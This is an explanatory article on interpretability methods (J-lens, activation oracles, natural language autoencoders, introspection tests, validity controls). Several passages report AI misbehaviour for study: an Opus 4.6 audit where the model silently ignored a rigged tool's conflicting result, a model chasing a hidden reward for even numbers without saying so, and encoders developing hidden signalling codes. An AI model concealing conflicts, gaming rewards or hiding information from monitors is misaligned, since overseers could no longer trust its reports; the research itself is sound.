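new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, c holds the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the vectors are at right angles and have length 1, and h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the swap, h contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of h is unchanged.

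Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read from. People can report conscious information, bring it to mind deliberately, reason with it and apply it to new tasks, while routine processing continues without it. The researchers tested whether the J-space has each of these properties.

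### Reporting a concept, and holding one in mind

Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the J-lens is designed to find directions that make the model say particular words.

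A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report what it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector during the user's message, the model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. This worked for most concepts. The vector makes the word available for a report, rather than just forcing the model to say it.

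To study deliberate control, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as asked, so its output contained no trace of either task.

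The target concept almost never appeared without such an instruction. When the model was told to think about the concept, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore it, the concept appeared less often but still sometimes, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Models have less control than these results suggest, because merely mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

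In a related test with 40 concepts, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about the concept. The concept nearly always appeared anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but the instruction alone may bring up these words.

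### Steps on the way to an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Researchers found the concept "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

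Another possible explanation is that the "spider" vector already contains some of "8", so exchanging it for "ant" also brings in some "6". If so, exchanging the answers directly should work at the same depth, but exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers. However, when Nanda's group repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, both exchanges worked about equally well on some prompts. The alternative explanation may therefore hold for some questions, at least in that model.

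It does not easily explain the other examples. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the final position, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8% of the layers later, and 49 came first only near the end. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote a couplet, "fight" appeared in the readout at the start of the second line, which became "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, so the line ended in "morning light". This agrees with the planning that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs.

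Nanda was particularly impressed by a test in which the model had to choose between A and B. Its last choice had been A, and the prompt stated that the outcome had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda sees no good reason for the model to represent a strategy there except to use it.

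However, these experiments do not rule out that some other part of the activation represents the same concept and influences the answer just as much. To check, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts that involve that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The remainder held about 93% of the variance in the naming test and 85% to 90% in the reasoning test.

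| What the researchers exchanged | Naming test: new item among top five answers | Reasoning test: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the separate vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it shows that the rest of the activation had little effect, most of which depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. This is strong evidence that, on these tasks, a small part of the activation accounts for most of the concept's effect on the answer. A probe could therefore easily find a concept in a part of the activation that has little effect on the answer.

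### One vector for many questions

If the J-space works as a shared store, different circuits should be able to use the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "France" vector with the "China" vector in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China.

The full test was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when the exchange was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the vectors for number words may not match how it represents numbers. The model therefore seems to reuse some concepts flexibly, but this experiment does not show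 that it does so in general.

### What the model does without the J-space

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's appearance there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

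In other cases the information enters the J-space only when the task calls for it. A model that continues text with fixed line widths must track how many characters are in a line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number.

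They also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was about to say, so the test would target reasoning more than speech. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or grammar, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

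On school mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written working then holds information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, the J-lens is most useful when the text reveals little about the model's reasoning.

But it would be a mistake to treat the J-space as a complete record of hidden reasoning. The line-break experiment shows that a model can compute something and act on it without any sign in the J-lens. A harmful habit that training had made sufficiently automatic might work in the same way, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. (They also used the J-lens in safety audits and based a training method on it.)

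### Which layers, and how much they hold

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has these properties from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, where the same concepts tend to persist from one position to the next. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly show the next token.

These measurements all depend on the J-lens, which might fail in early layers. To avoid this problem, one experiment replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something changes at about that depth, though it may not be the start of a workspace.

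About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but the J-space holds fewer separate ideas than that. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them soon appeared, including those it had not yet read, so it was evidently representing the category. After the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

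Other parts of the model also treat J-lens vectors differently. MLP layers amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads are especially good at copying them between positions. Removing the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected thought from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce it. Removing the top heads changed the next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

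### Is this a workspace, and does it concern experience?

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that Gurnee and colleagues tested, consider the J-space a close parallel to the human workspace. Their main reservation was that the first draft did not demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The experiment with mixed countries partly addresses this. They still see large differences. For example, the brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction, although its layers and the rereading of its own text may partly serve the same function.

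Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests used on people. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country implied or any other country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's answers when it had to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it had to name a different one. This fits the theory well, since resisting an automatic response is a standard example of a task that requires conscious control.

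Patrick Butlin and colleagues, mostly at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that models have some representations available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified system, with shared mechanisms that determine what enters the system and what it affects. In the traditional theory, the workspace also connects specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues provide no evidence of such modules. Butlin's group adds that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so their large effects inside the model are less surprising. This objection especially weakens the result on MLP layers. It applies less to the distinction between flexible and routine tasks, because the definition of the J-lens doesn't imply that distinction.

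All of this concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether there is anything it is like to be the model. They found that suppressing part of the J-space made the model describe its own processing in flatter, more mechanical language. But its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the result seems to concern how the model writes about experience in general, and it is not evidence that what the model writes about itself is true.

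The reviewers disagree about what the results imply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of how conscious information is processed would leave nothing about experience unexplained. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced. They remain highly uncertain whether the models are conscious, partly because experience may require a living body or some other condition that a theory based on humans takes for granted. The results barely changed Nanda's view.

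### Replications and better lenses

Nanda's group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B before the original work appeared. They computed the J-lens from only 25 short texts, and even ten seem to work well. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean", and the group made the new observation that these tokens appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous. Preliminary tests suggest that the tokens help the model settle on an interpretation.

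In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also better at recovering the few tokens after that, a task that should have favoured the J-lens. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and predicting upcoming text is a different task from finding an unspoken intermediate step. The result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works in small, old models, but it provides little evidence about whether large models have a workspace.

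A more direct challenge concerns the early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) proposes that errors build up as the Jacobian passes back through many layers. The R-lens reduces them by treating the normalisation factors and part of each nonlinear step as constants. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but only at layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. In most of the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did.

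This is good evidence that some of the noise in early readouts comes from the lens, not the model. It doesn't contradict the experiment with mixed countries, because a model may represent a word early and commit to one interpretation later. But it does make it less likely that verbalisable concepts first appear at the 38% boundary.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported a further improvement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original average gives every position equal weight, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight the clusters, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It also adopts the R-lens corrections and filters out spurious words. The final lens is still one matrix per layer. It found unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde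 and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

Each of these lenses returns a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how its concepts are related. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, a reader can guess the connection, but "leverage" and "shutdown" could belong to a plan, a fear or a summary of the email the model has just read.

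## Can a model's internal states be translated into plain language?

Several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences, which can express how concepts are related, unlike the lenses' word lists. These descriptions are easy to read, but it is hard to check whether they are accurate.

### From labels to answers

The first automatic descriptions covered one unit at a time. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed a language model the inputs on which a GPT-2 neuron was most active and asked it what those inputs had in common. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Others later applied the procedure to SAE features. But a description can score well by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the neuron responds to. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language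 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI team itself gave this warning, and that such a label may fail when the data change.

An activation oracle instead takes in whole activations, along with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, after rescaling v to the same length:

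new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" It was trained on about a million examples that paired activations with correct answers. Some came from chats in which a system prompt had told the assistant how to behave, and some from seven existing classification datasets. In the largest share, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This task works with any text and needs no labels, because the correct tokens are already in the text.

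In one test, the models under study produced hints about a secret word but had learned never to output it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also recovered some invented facts about fictional people from models fine-tuned on those facts, when the prompt contained only the person's name. Accuracy on this task was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy.

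Oracles are unreliable, however, and their answers don't indicate uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and that they produced false details stated with confidence when researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of text near the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat methods that read activations on some common tests, so those tests can't show that a method reads anything beyond the prompt. The secret words and invented facts are better evidence because the prompts did not contain them.

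### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle also depends on someone knowing what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method that needs no question, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target model.

The verbaliser V is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages z. The reconstructor R is a copy cut off after the layer that h came from, which in most of the experiments was about two thirds of the way through the model. It reads only z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its state at the last token into an estimate of h. Training minimises the squared error of this round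 trip:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

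An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking" about at the cut. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about the activation.

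The second stage uses reinforcement learning because the verbaliser samples its words, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling in the ordinary way. In the open-model version, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. By the end of training, the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

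The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

### Do the descriptions match what the model does?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were garbled.

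The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would follow if the activation held a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. The steering shows that the state affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right word for it. (The model's preference for even numbers was also fragile,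 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

The most useful case comes from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, using a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and went back to that result. An attribution graph supported this account: features for "ends in 91" were already active on the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The NLA's explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive, but the graph doesn't settle this.

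The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found another kind of code in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair came to rely on false statements that worked as signals. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of them. Paraphrasing might not expose such a code, because it would preserve the false statements.

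Descriptions also became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On classification questions about the input, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% after the warm start to 86%. A model given the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

### Confabulation

NLAs often make things up. According to one NLA's output, a passage about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details such as names and quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and give more weight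 to repeated claims. But they could test these rules only on claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

In the Claude models, the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, even though removing a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the source text.

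One of their examples suggests how a false claim can still be useful to the reconstructor. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA produces "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but two sound a little like Grizzell. The reward favours any wording that helps recover the activation, whether or not it is true.

Most specific claims may not even affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took 1,517 of them from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the description. Lek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which NLAs with different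 warm starts reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although some gave much less plausible descriptions than others. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence in a description is true.

Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for helping to recover the activation from noisy copies. A description therefore gets credit for ruling possibilities out, even when it does not improve the best single guess. Squared error gives no credit in that case, for example when a description narrows the possible activations to two that point in opposite directions. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Gemma, with similar usefulness overall, but most claims were still unsupported.

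### A description without a mechanism

Even an accurate description would not show how the model uses the activation. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that NLAs fail as a means of understanding because nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it. He argues that they may also fail as a safety tool, because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Šekrst and Geld attribute the problem to the training objective, because a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, the model's answer could have proved their explanation wrong. An NLA's score is a much less independent check, because it comes from a reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser.

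Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this, calling the verbaliser a black box that could infer things the activation does not contain. They reply that NLAs are an easy way to generate hypotheses, which other methods can then test. The rigged tool is one example, and in another an NLA led them to faulty training data. They also see an advantage over oracles, because asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, and an NLA gets no such cue.

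This is a good defence wherever another method can check the hypothesis. It also assumes that the hypotheses are better than those a careful reader would form from the transcript alone, and the evidence for that is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who include developers of both oracles and NLAs, collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and edited the prompts to test what caused them. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Another model then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the output of oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated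 the link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same tools have helped in tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something. They may be most useful when the transcript contains few clues. An NLA takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so running one on everything a model writes would take too much compute.

### Asking the model itself

Since the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, perhaps the model could report on its own activations without this training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gave Claude models the same kind of injected-thought test that Gurnee and colleagues used. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. When the injected vector came from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a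 thought about loudness or shouting.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such a report introspective. The report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, so it matters that Opus reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to say the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that this last condition is met.

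Noticing an injected concept and naming it seem to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

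*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Features soon after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". The base model lacks this circuit and reports an injection about equally often with and without one. In another model, whose training stages are public, the ability appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. But later training also suppresses these reports. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Prompting can also raise detection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document arguing that AI introspection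 is possible.

What the models detect is less clear. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual. The size of the disturbance can't be the whole explanation, because *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three smaller models could not locate random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors.

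Models also fail to report some of their internal states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and a probe could still read it at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. A model's failure to mention a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent.

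## How can anyone tell whether a mechanistic explanation is true?

No single experiment can establish that a mechanistic explanation is true, but different experiments rule out different errors. For example, one claim is that GPT-2 small stores the order of the two names along one direction in its activations when it predicts who received the drink from John. Four kinds of evidence could support this claim, each more demanding than the last.

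| Evidence | Test of the claim | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The reading along the direction differs when "Mary" comes first and when "John" does | The direction has nothing to do with name order | The model may never use it |
| Intervention | Changing the reading makes the model give the other name | The direction cannot affect the answer | The change may work by a route the model doesn't normally use |
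| Prediction | The same change works in sentences that played no part in finding the direction | The direction fits only the original examples | Another explanation may predict the same results |
| Comparison | The explanation beats its rivals, and the method finds nothing as good in a random network | The method would have produced this result anyway | There may be rivals that nobody has considered |

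Explanations have failed at every one of these levels.

### Patterns that change with the text

Many descriptions of neurons rest only on correlation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model. In text from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

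To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of random sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. Across four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

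Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to geometry. BERT represents similar sentences by nearby vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but its two remedies are easy to apply. Researchers can use several collections of text and check whether random directions look just as meaningful. A stricter test is to write new texts from a description and see whether they activate the neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did.

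### Interventions that create the effect they measure

Intervening on a direction is supposed to show whether the model uses it, but the result can mislead when researchers find the direction by training. In distributed alignment search, they adjust a direction until copying activations along it changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units. Given a number x, the network computes the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals x. The first value varies with x but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

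Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch it with activations from a run on 5, along the direction that weights the first two values equally. The patch makes the sum of those two values match the other run, by adding the same amount to each:

hidden values for 1: (1, 0, 1)

hidden values for 5: (5, 0, 5)

after the patch: (3, 2, 1)

output: 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The network now gives the output for 5, although the patch did not change the third value. The first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch carried that difference into the second value, which is normally dormant.

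Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction for name order in an MLP layer where Wang and colleagues had found no important role. The layer sits between the heads that pass on the position of the name to avoid and the name movers that use this position. Patching along the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 entries of the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction they trained in the residual stream reversed the preference, with an effect of 140.7%, and kept nearly all of that effect in a similar check.

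In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents things. They also calculate that even the third hidden value in the toy network would fail the check, because removing its disconnected part leaves 20% of the effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, this calculation leaves the remaining part at its shortened length. The test that Makelov and colleagues describe patches along the whole line through that part, which gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so a network with a single output is too simple for the check to distinguish the two.

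Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that a component may matter even if it can't change the answer alone. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly point out that such a direction may not work for any other facts, and that researchers should always test on new examples.

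A successful patch shows that a direction can control the answer, but not that it normally does. Patching the whole component as well is an easy check that would have raised suspicion here.

### Results that an untrained network also gives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

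*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of control, and that researchers should run their whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question. They can easily make such a network by replacing a model's weights with random numbers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, and a model then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest.

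The likely reason is that even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. It gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, so an SAE can easily find features for single words, and these are easy to describe. In a control where each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the descriptions did little better than chance. The features did differ in that those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score for descriptions is poor evidence that SAEs learn anything from trained models, but not that they learn nothing.

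A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of the SAEs' own parts fixed at random values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on how well descriptions fitted (0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, feature directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That still allows a good deal of learning, since such a direction can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point. Good scores for that version are therefore less damaging to SAEs than they look.

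Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects of features are additive. Their test distinguishes SAE directions from random ones, which the usual scores apparently do not, so it partly addresses the worry that SAE directions are no better than random.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the method to B random networks and computes

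p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them match, because p is then 1/21.

The test changes the interpretation of some familiar results. At every layer, probes on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than the random versions only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, but much of this map was already in the word embeddings, before any layer had run. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers reduced this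 to about 38%. The trained layers did better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model.

The right control depends on the claim. Comparing the model with a fully random network tests whether training made any difference, while comparing it with one that has random layers on top of trained embeddings tests whether the trained layers add anything beyond the embeddings. Passing either test is not enough, because an explanation can describe something the model learned and still be wrong about how it works.

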